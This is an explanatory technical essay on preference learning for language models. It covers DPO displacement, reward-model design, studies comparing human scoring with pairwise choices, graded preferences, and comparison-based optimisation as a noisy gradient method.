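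To show this in the simplest case, Razin and colleagues trained small language models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer was a single token. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never". After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs that trained stably. The largest fall in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01.

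The rise of "Yes" didn't last, and by step 25 the largest gains had gone to variants of "no", mainly lower-case "no" with a space before it. The effect also differed between models. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself gained most in all ten runs, and variants of "yes" were among the top gainers in only a few. So the experiment shows that training can temporarily favour the opposite answer, but not that the model usually still favours it when training ends.

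A language model summarises the prompt as a vector and has a vector for each token. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the prompt's, the more probable the token is. Training on a comparison moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" includes the negative meaning.

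In a toy example, each word's vector has two entries, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is as a reply. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). Moving the prompt's vector by that amount leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they become 69%, 1% and 30%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, which lowers the loss, but only "Yes" has become more probable.

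In a real model, training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one prompt and one-token answers, the chosen answer cannot lose probability if the prompt's vector stays fixed. Displacement, in which the chosen answer does lose probability, occurs when the movement of the prompt's vector outweighs the effect of changing the tokens' vectors.

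Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. Two chat models each answered several hundred unsafe prompts twice, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse, but it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The researchers used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, which may have enlarged the effect. They also acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in ordinary instruction training.

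The best remedy they found was to discard pairs of similar answers. They measured similarity using the internal vectors the model computes as it processes each answer. On general preference data, this measure correctly ranked groups of comparisons by how much displacement they caused, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Keeping only the 5% of safety comparisons with the least similar answers raised the refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the similar pairs and uses them to choose between perturbed versions of the model.

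Training against a separate reward model offers some protection against drift towards answers outside the training data, although the reward model also learns only from differences. If probability moves to "Yes", the language model starts to write "Yes", and a low score from the reward model makes that answer less likely again. The KL penalty also applies to every answer the language model writes. DPO applies β only to the answers in its training data, so nothing in its loss directly opposes a drift towards other answers.

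### Is the Bradley-Terry model necessary?

Both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which people originally used to rate players who meet many opponents. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this use with reward modelling. In an online arena where people compare chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, while an answer in a reward model's training set typically appears in just one. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can still learn the answers' values under certain smoothness assumptions, given enough comparisons.

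But they also argue that the formula isn't necessary. A reward model that only has to pick the best of several answers needs to rank them correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between their scores don't matter. They propose using an ordinary classifier instead. They label each chosen answer a win and each rejected answer a loss, ignore which answers were in the same pair, and train the classifier to predict the label from the answer. The reward is the classifier's estimate of the answer's log-odds of winning, which resembles the fitness in Christiano's evolutionary sketch.

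Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, varying the language model, the dataset, the method of sampling answers, the number of comparisons and the error rate of the labels. They used existing reward models as stand-ins for human raters and added random errors to the labels. They tested each new reward model by having it choose the best of 500 answers to each prompt, then scoring its choice with the stand-in rater.

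The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labeling errors increased. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall advantage is surprising because the simulated raters made errors according to a logistic function of the difference in reward, which is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

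The test is inconclusive for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter there. Doubling every reward leaves the best of 500 answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on the penalised objective as halving β. In the three-answer example with β = 1, doubling the rewards would raise the probability of answer C from 34% to 66%. Real raters' errors may also depend on more than the difference in quality between answers.

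The researchers also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality and comparing them with each other often taught the reward model little. However, people might have trouble comparing a poem with a tax explanation, which simulated raters can do easily.

### Human comparisons in current training

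*Preference Data*, another chapter of Lambert's book, describes collecting human comparisons as one of the most opaque parts of the process. Professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular language models, but the balance between human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

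Human comparisons are expensive, which is one reason to look for alternatives. Lambert gives the example of a contract for about $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away much of the early data. Developers also prefer comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so they need new data as the model changes. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The 2017 experiments needed fresh comparisons for the same reason.

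Many new teams therefore skip human data and use AI judges or existing reward models. People can guide an AI judge with a written rubric, which Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023 as a source of extra comparisons about safety. In their study, people and GPT-4 compared summaries from DPO and PPO. GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. This makes GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for one rater on this task, but it doesn't show that the judgments of either are correct.

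For some tasks, a program can decide which response is better. In mathematics, it can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also gives the example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check whether a poem meets this requirement, or create a pair by prompting a model once with the requirement and once without it. Tasks with checkable answers may not need comparisons. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which train on single answers labelled correct or incorrect, and process reward models, which train on labels for each step of the reasoning.

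These sources suit different purposes. A program can verify a sum but not the tone of a letter. An AI judge costs less than a person, but its standard for judging must come from another source. Human judges often report more than which answer is better. An early project at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Before training the reward model, the researchers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers.

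## Why can comparing be easier than scoring, and when is it not?

The usual reason for asking raters to choose between answers, rather than score each one, is that people choose more reliably than they score. There is good evidence for this when people estimate physical quantities such as distances, but much weaker evidence when they judge a chatbot's answers. Asking only for a choice also seems to waste information, as does discarding the strength of a preference, which Anthropic's researchers did.

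A person who scores sees one output at a time and reports a number, whereas a person who compares sees two outputs together and reports a choice. A rater can also see two outputs together and report a number for the gap between them, as Christiano's function C(a, a′) allowed. Most arguments for comparing support seeing the outputs together rather than reporting a choice, while most of those for scoring support reporting a number rather than seeing one output at a time.

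### Why a number is hard to give

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano says he found ratings hard because he often had no absolute sense of how good an action was. His judgement depended on the alternatives and on what the system was capable of. This causes trouble during training, because the system improves and the rater comes to expect more. A summary that earns 0.8 in the first week might earn only 0.5 in the sixth, so the reward model has to learn from different labels for work of the same quality. When a rater compares two outputs side by side, a change in expectations affects both alike.

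A rater could instead fix a standard at the start and keep to it. Christiano objects that the scores would have to be both sensitive and consistent, and that each requirement makes the other harder to meet. If two outputs of slightly different quality get the same score, training doesn't reward the small improvement. A 100-point scale can record a one-point improvement, but that is smaller than the error introduced when a rater is three points more generous after lunch, or when a colleague is always three points stricter. The problem is worst early in training, when all the outputs are bad and their scores would all be near the bottom of the scale. Christiano thought comparisons were especially promising at that stage.

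Separate scores also add noise, even if they are right on average. Suppose two answers' true values differ by half a point, and a rater's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the better answer gets the higher score only 64% of the time. If 80% of the error variance instead comes from something that affects both answers equally when the rater sees them together, such as the rater's mood, that part cancels in a direct comparison, and the better answer wins 79% of the time. The 80% is invented, and a rater who scores two answers a minute apart would be in much the same mood for both, so the real advantage has to be measured by experiment.

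Psychologists have found a similar weakness with simpler material. In an absolute identification task, a person might hear tones from a numbered set, one at a time, and have to name each one's number. According to Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, people do surprisingly badly at this compared with how well they can tell the same stimuli apart. They propose that people judge the difference between the current stimulus and the previous one, then combine it with the feedback they received last time, rather than consulting a long-term memory of absolute magnitudes. If people were told the last tone was number 4 and this one seems slightly louder, they answer 5.

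When people estimated the loudness of successive sounds, their consecutive estimates correlated at about 0.7 if the sound was repeated, but at only 0.1 after a large change. To explain this, Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, proposes that people compare each stimulus with the previous one as greater, less or about the same, and that this comparison becomes more variable as the difference grows. On his account, people can't judge the size of a difference absolutely either, which is a problem for asking raters how much better one answer is than another.

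If people judge written answers as the theory says they judge tones, a rater who scores a series of answers is already comparing each with the one before, but the data set records only the score. A paired question also records which answer was used for comparison. The theory is disputed, and *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two experiments as evidence against relative judgement as the basis of absolute identification. Tones also vary along a single dimension, while answers vary in accuracy, interest, politeness and organisation.

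### What the 2017 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people could give them much more consistently than scores, especially for the robotics tasks and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience, without giving figures. In their experiment with scores, a program rather than a person gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error.

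On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on these totals. The team attributed this to large variation in the size of the rewards, which made the totals hard to predict. For example, if three clips have total rewards of 1, 2 and 200, predicting 180 for the last clip adds 400 to the squared error, while predicting 1.5 for each of the others adds only 0.5 together. Learning which of those two is better would therefore reduce the error very little. With comparisons, the choice between the clips worth 1 and 2 counts as much as any other.

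In the Atari games, the team clipped the rewards so that the model effectively had to predict only their sign, which removed the problem of scale. Training on comparisons and training on scores still gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better.

These results concern the learner's difficulty with scale rather than the rater's, because the program's scores were perfectly accurate and consistent. Rescaling the totals differently might have removed much of scoring's disadvantage on the robotics tasks, although the team notes that clipping would not have worked there because the relative sizes of the rewards matter.

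### Tests with a known answer

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to one of two versions of a task. One version asked for numbers, such as the ages of ten people in photographs. The other showed the same items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number, and counted how often each method got the order wrong.

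| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
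| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so the figures for those two tasks are the share of answers on which people disagreed with each other.

Comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks, so scores can be less informative than choices even though anyone can turn scores into choices afterwards. Scores would be at least as informative if people compared two things by first giving each a number, but Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't.

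The gap is widest where people have little feel for the unit, such as miles between cities. It is only two percentage points for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's answers. The times also make comparing look faster than it is per answer, because they are medians for a whole task and putting the items in pairs halves the number of answers each person gives. Per answer, comparing took roughly half as long as scoring for distances and spelling mistakes, about the same time for ages and pitches, and longer for taglines.

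*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) later reanalyzed six of these experiments to test whether the direct choices and the choices derived from scores followed the same distribution. The evidence of a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks (ages, search results and taglines). That doesn't necessarily mean the difference was larger, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of answers, which ranged from 388 to 1,000.

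Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better estimates, because each choice also contains less information than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true quantities from the answers of five random people in each group, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. The squared error for distances was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores, and for pitches it was 0.44 and 0.51. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between repetitions. Comparisons gave a more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

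They also derived a rule for choosing between the methods. Suppose people give n answers about m items, and their scores have random errors with variance σ_c². The best achievable squared error per item is then mσ_c²/n. For comparisons with error variance σ_o², under Thurstone's model, it is at most

(5/κ²) × mσ_o²/n,

where κ is a number between 0 and ¼ that shrinks as the true values spread out relative to the noise, because near-certain wins reveal little about the size of a gap. Both expressions contain m/n, so collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better. Only the noise and the range of true values matter, a conclusion that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also reaches.

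The theorem's constants are too loose to settle most real cases. Since κ is at most ¼, 5/κ² is at least 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if scores have at least 80 times the error variance of comparisons. Shah and colleagues suggest a more practical approach: trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known.

### Ratings and choices about chatbot answers

Most chatbot answers can't be checked this way, because nobody knows their true quality. Researchers have instead measured whether people agree with each other, and whether scores and choices lead to the same winner.

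In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They converted the ratings into choices and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs. According to the detailed results, the two disagreed 59.4% of the time for people and 58% of the time for the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.

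Most of this disagreement comes from ties. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between ratings and choices, scored the same way, is 63%. Much of the disagreement between the methods may therefore arise because any two people judging the same answers will often differ.

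Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, can separate the two effects better, because the same people did both tasks. They asked 33 annotators on a graduate course to score answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, to choose between them and state how much better the winner was. The study covered 720 pairs, and two people judged each one. Agreement was moderate for both tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for graded choices. (Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

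Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing is easier or less ambiguous than scoring. They reduced both scores and choices to a winner or a tie for each pair. Two people gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs when they scored and 59% when they chose, while a single person's scores and choices matched on 60%. Switching between scoring and choosing therefore changed the verdict almost as often as switching people did. The pairs that caused serious disagreement were also mostly different in the two tasks, which suggests that the tasks partly measure different things.

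Scores and choices agree much more closely when people give them in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators at a data company rate two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then choose between them on a six-step scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the graded choice at 0.90, compared with 0.55 for the corresponding correlation in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Averaging over several annotators explains part of the gap, but people who have just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 also know which one they are supposed to prefer.

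Even so, choices added some information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a preferred answer after averaging. A five-point scale is too coarse to capture some differences, which is the loss of sensitivity that Christiano described. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no option to call a tie, to make them look harder for small differences, so some of those preferences may be weak.

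Agreement on the graded choices was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs with widely spread judgements or no overall winner. This selection was bound to raise agreement, so 0.88 measures agreement in the cleaned data set rather than people's ability to compare.

Whether people score or choose, then, a single judgement of an answer is unreliable. To estimate how many raters are needed for a reliable average, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate answers to 100 prompts, with two answers per prompt. People rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100, either as text or as synthetic speech. The reliability of one rater, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.24 for text and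 0.31 for speech. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech.

These figures are close to what a standard formula predicts. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For text, the formula gives 0.49 with three raters and 0.74 with nine. The figures apply to the slider scores, not to the choices the same people made afterwards, so they don't show how many people a reliable comparison needs. High agreement also wouldn't prove the raters were right, since they might share a bias.

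Bansal and colleagues found that training a reward model on choices had a large advantage over training it on ratings only when people also judged the results by choosing. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People judged these answers against those of a stronger model. When they judged by choosing, the small model's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When they judged by rating, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 4.3.

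### Answers made up on the spot

Averaging would correct for low reliability if the cause were random error around a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no such opinion. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no view, or formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. In one classic finding, people choose A over B but give B the higher number, so their preference depends on how they are asked.

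Their own evidence comes from two data sets of scores, not comparisons. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

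The errors didn't cancel out. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than those in the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who is in the sample. The remaining annotators were not necessarily right, since someone who marks everything as very harmful would also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

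The greeting example supports Christiano's case for comparisons, because a person with no standard for greetings is unlikely to score one consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But comparisons wouldn't solve every problem they describe. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. If so, the same change of view could reverse a comparison between the neutral answer and a blunt one. And a person asked to choose between two equally good greetings may guess, in which case the data set will still record the guess as a win for one of them.

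### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. For example, if one option has a 90% chance of winning, the choice carries about 0.47 bits. A score from 1 to 100 could carry up to 6.6 bits, although noise destroys much of that. The difference matters when there are many options. Ranking 100 answers with certainty can take 525 or more comparisons, even if raters make no errors, whereas 100 sufficiently precise scores would be enough.

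A choice also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since one wins even when both are dangerous. Wang and colleagues therefore let annotators mark both answers as invalid, and excluded those judgements from the data. This keeps meaningless wins out of training, but it also means the reward model doesn't learn from those judgements that both answers were bad.

The most serious omission from a comparison may be how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. Such trade-offs occur in real training. In one DPO run they examined, the loss fell on average but rose for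 27% of prompts.

No training method can always find the best model from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The proof uses two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter, so one prefers model A and the other prefers model B. Their choices produce identical data, so any method must give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

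Whitfill and Slocum make two objections to inferring how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it, as the Bradley-Terry model does. First, most data sets contain only one comparison of any given pair. Second, how often people choose an answer reflects how obvious the difference is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns the two improvements about the same value.

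The theorem covers only choices between two answers to the same prompt, so it is narrower than the paper's claim that comparisons can't identify the best model. A developer who compared two whole models would determine which was better without giving either a score. But comparing whole models takes far more work. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

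### Asking how much better

The simplest remedy is to let raters grade how strongly they prefer their choice, as both Anthropic and Wang and colleagues did, and then use the grade in training. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to use it. One required a larger gap in reward when the preference was stronger. The other multiplied the loss for each comparison by 1, 2 or 3, so a strong choice counted as if the rater had made it three times.

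They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require identifying the better answer. Training on plain choices gave a score of 91.5. Requiring a larger gap also gave 91.5, while multiplying the loss gave 92.7. Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave 93.0, and training that model further on graded choices gave 93.7. The differences are small, but they suggest that ratings are no worse than choices for training a reward model when the same careful annotators provide both, and that each contains information the other lacks.

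Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, instead of grading each answer. This produced more than 25,000 judgements. The raters reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per judgement. They still saw two answers side by side, so the method keeps the main advantage of comparing while also measuring how strongly they preferred one answer.

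To use these prices, they changed the DPO loss so that the difference between the two implicit rewards had to match the price. They first tried this on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

In ordinary training on the real data, the benefit was smaller. Both methods favoured the preferred answer about 51% of the time on new examples, barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted the examples by price, the model trained on prices scored 56.7% and the one trained on choices scored 52.8%. The model trained on prices did better on differences of substance, and the one trained on choices did better on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win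 rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. In a larger simulated experiment, average reward rose by 50%, but the training data contained the exact gaps, without any human error.

People may find graded questions harder. In a robotics study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found it slightly but consistently easier to choose between two movements, with "about equal" as an option, than to give feedback on a graded scale. Laming's theory also suggests that large differences would get the least reliable grades, and those differences matter most in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

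Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, estimate how strong a preference is without asking for a number. In their method, the distinguishability query, a person sees two pairs of clips, indicates which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. The first answer suggests which pair has the larger gap between its clips, and the person never has to judge the harder pair.

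Asking which pair of outcomes is easier to distinguish can show whether to take the gamble in Knox and colleagues' analysis, which ordinary comparisons could not. The choice was between a safe 0 points and an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, because winning then differs from 0 by more than losing does, but not if the prize is 9. In experiments, Feng and colleagues found the method particularly useful in classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most for choosing the right policy.

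The inference works only if pairs that are easier to tell apart also differ more in value. That is plausible for a robot's movements, but much less so for text. A reader can spot a spelling mistake at once but may need medical training to spot a wrong dose, even though the wrong dose matters more.

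## How does choosing between two noisy parameter settings by loss train a model?

Choosing the setting with the lower loss is enough to train a model, because the choice shows which of two opposite directions lowers the loss. Unlike a person, a computer comparing two losses doesn't get tired and can't mistake an obvious difference for an important one. It also has both losses as numbers, so it has less reason than a person to report only a choice.

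### What one choice reveals

The basic procedure perturbs two copies of the parameters θ independently, but the mathematics is simpler when the perturbations are opposites. In that case, the two copies are θ + σu and θ − σu, where σ is a small distance and u is a random vector of length 1, equally likely to point in any direction. The copy with the lower loss L becomes the new θ.

If g is the gradient of the loss at θ, then for small σ

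L(θ ± σu) ≈ L(θ) ± σ(u·g) + ½σ²c.

Here u·g is the slope of the loss in the direction u, found by multiplying the matching entries of u and g and adding the results. The curvature c is how quickly that slope changes in the same direction. The curvature term is the same for both copies, so it cancels when the computer subtracts one loss from the other. The difference is about 2σ(u·g), and its sign shows which copy is on the downhill side.

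Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient g is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, −0.8). Then u·g = 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so the loss falls in the direction u and the copy at θ + σu wins. Moving there raises the first parameter, which on its own would increase the loss, but also lowers the second, which reduces the loss by more.

A single step may therefore be mostly sideways. Over many steps, the sideways parts cancel because they have no preferred direction, and the downhill parts add up. The average step points straight down the gradient, and when d is large its length is about σ√(2/(πd)).

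Suppose the computer stays at θ, makes n choices and averages the winning directions. The downhill part of the average is still about √(2/(πd)), but the sideways part shrinks to about 1/√n. The two parts are equal when n = πd/2, or about 1.57d, and the average then points about 45 degrees away from the steepest way down.

| Parameters (d) | Average downhill progress per choice | Choices for a direction within about 45° |
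|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08σ | 157 |
| 10,000 | 0.008σ | 15,700 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025σ | 1.57 billion |

A closely related method has trained language models with only 30 perturbed copies per step, although these figures make choosing between two noisy settings look unworkable for a language model.

### What the size of the difference adds

A computer that has both losses can also use the size of the difference. The two-point estimate of the gradient is

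ĝ = d × [L(θ + σu) − L(θ − σu)] / (2σ) × u.

In the example with two parameters, this gives 2 × (−1.4) × (0.6, −0.8) = (−1.68, 2.24). That is a poor estimate of (3, 4), but for small σ the average over all directions u is (3, 4).

The two-point estimate gives a direction little weight if the loss hardly changes along it, whereas a choice gives every direction the same weight. By the same calculation as before, the two-point estimate needs about d pairs to get within 45 degrees, so ignoring the size of the loss difference requires only about 57% more pairs. The gap is larger if the computer can measure the losses exactly and chooses d directions at right angles to one another, because the two-point estimates then recover the whole gradient, which d choices can't do.

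Choosing by loss also discards the length of the gradient. The procedure moves a distance σ whether the slope is steep or almost flat, so near a minimum it keeps jumping back and forth unless σ shrinks. Steps based on the two-point estimate shorten automatically as the slope flattens. But one enormous loss can't dominate an average of choices, and replacing every loss with its logarithm wouldn't change any choice. Comparisons had the same advantage in the 2017 robotics tasks, where the rewards varied greatly in size.

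### Two kinds of noise

The perturbation σu is noise that the computer adds on purpose and can reproduce exactly. Error in measuring the loss is a different kind of noise, which usually arises because the computer evaluates each copy on only a sample of the data.

Suppose the true losses of two copies differ by 0.01, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the measured difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, seven times the true difference, and the better copy has the lower measured loss only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 evaluations of each copy makes the error ten times smaller and raises this to 92%.

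| Evaluations of each copy | Better copy wins, true difference 0.01 | Better copy wins, true difference 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 92% | 56% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 92% |

A loss difference one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many evaluations to detect equally well. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) gives this inverse-square rule as a reason random search needs so many evaluations when a model has many parameters, since each perturbation changes the loss very little.

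Evaluating both copies on the same data also makes the comparison more reliable, and it takes less computation. A batch with difficult examples raises both losses, and most of the increase cancels in the comparison. If 90% of the error variance is common to both copies, a single evaluation of each picks the better copy 67% of the time, as often as ten evaluations of each on separate data. The computer still has to change the batch from time to time, or it will favour copies that suit those particular examples.

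Another remedy is to use a larger perturbation. The difference between the losses grows in proportion to σ, but the measurement error doesn't. If σ is too large, however, the slope at θ no longer predicts which copy will have the lower loss.

One benefit of measurement error is that the frequency of wins indicates the size of a difference, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens. In the first row of the table, the better copy wins 6 percentage points above an even split when the difference is 0.01, and 0.6 points above when it is 0.001. As long as the differences are small compared with the error, the average of many noisy choices therefore also shows how steep the slope is, which exact choices don't.

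### Selection as a noisy gradient step

The same reasoning applies to a simple model of natural selection. A parent with genome θ, a list of numbers, produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, θ + δ. The mutation δ is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. Only one of the two survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving never falls as its fitness rises. If the copy survives, the genome is unchanged and the process repeats. One step ends when a mutant survives.

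Let F be fitness, p(δ) the probability of a mutation, and S the function that turns a difference in fitness into a chance of survival. For a tiny mutation the difference in fitness is about δ·∇F, so the probability that the next step is δ is proportional to

p(δ) × S(δ·∇F).

If mutations are symmetrically distributed, the average step points up the fitness gradient. Each mutation has a part along the gradient and a sideways part. Reversing the sideways part gives an equally likely mutation that is equally fit and survives equally often, so the sideways parts cancel on average. Reversing the part along the gradient also gives an equally likely mutation, but the one that points uphill survives at least as often as the one that points downhill. The average movement is therefore uphill, as long as fitness makes any difference to survival.

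If S is a logistic curve, for example, a mutant that is fitter by 0.2 survives 55% of the time, and one that is less fit by 0.2 survives 45% of the time. The proof extends to larger populations that exchange genes, provided mutations remain tiny and fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population. In nature it often does, because organisms compete.

This selection is a noisy gradient method, but it differs in several ways from stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most deep learning. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient on a random batch of data and multiplies it by a learning rate. One difference is how the length of the step depends on the size of the gradient. With a logistic S, doubling a small gradient roughly doubles the average step, as in gradient descent, but increasing an already large gradient barely lengthens it. If the setting with the lower loss is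 always chosen, the average step has the same length whatever the size of the gradient.

The noise is different too. Suppose the slopes for two parameters average zero over the data but always rise and fall together from one example to the next. Stochastic gradient descent then moves them together at random, while random mutations move them independently. Whether a mutation of finite size is kept depends on the fitness at the new point, so curvature affects the outcome, whereas a gradient step uses only the slope at the old point.

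Selection's unusual step length is no reason to avoid calling it a gradient method, since popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps and people still call them gradient methods. But the choice of optimiser affects how fast a network learns and which solution it reaches, and a proof about the average direction of tiny steps doesn't show that selection matches other gradient methods on either. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the mutations favour no direction, so the gradient is the only direction that the average of very small steps could follow.

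### How many comparisons any method needs

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht prove limits on what any algorithm can do with comparisons alone in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*. They assume that a comparison of two points is correct with a probability of at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ × |difference in loss|^(κ−1)},

where δ₀, μ and κ describe the oracle. If κ = 1, comparisons are equally reliable however close the two losses are. If κ = 2, their reliability falls towards 50% in proportion to the difference, which is what happens with normally distributed measurement errors and in Thurstone's model.

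The limits apply to the gap between the loss after T comparisons and the lowest possible loss, in the worst case among strongly convex functions. With κ = 1, no algorithm can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than e^(−cT/d), where c is a constant. With κ = 2, the limit is proportional to √(d/T), so making the gap one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many comparisons. The same limit applies to methods that use noisy loss values, but methods that use noisy gradients can shrink the gap in proportion to 1/T, so they need only ten times as many measurements for the same improvement. These limits assume independent errors. Jamieson and colleagues treat evaluations that share the same error as a separate problem.

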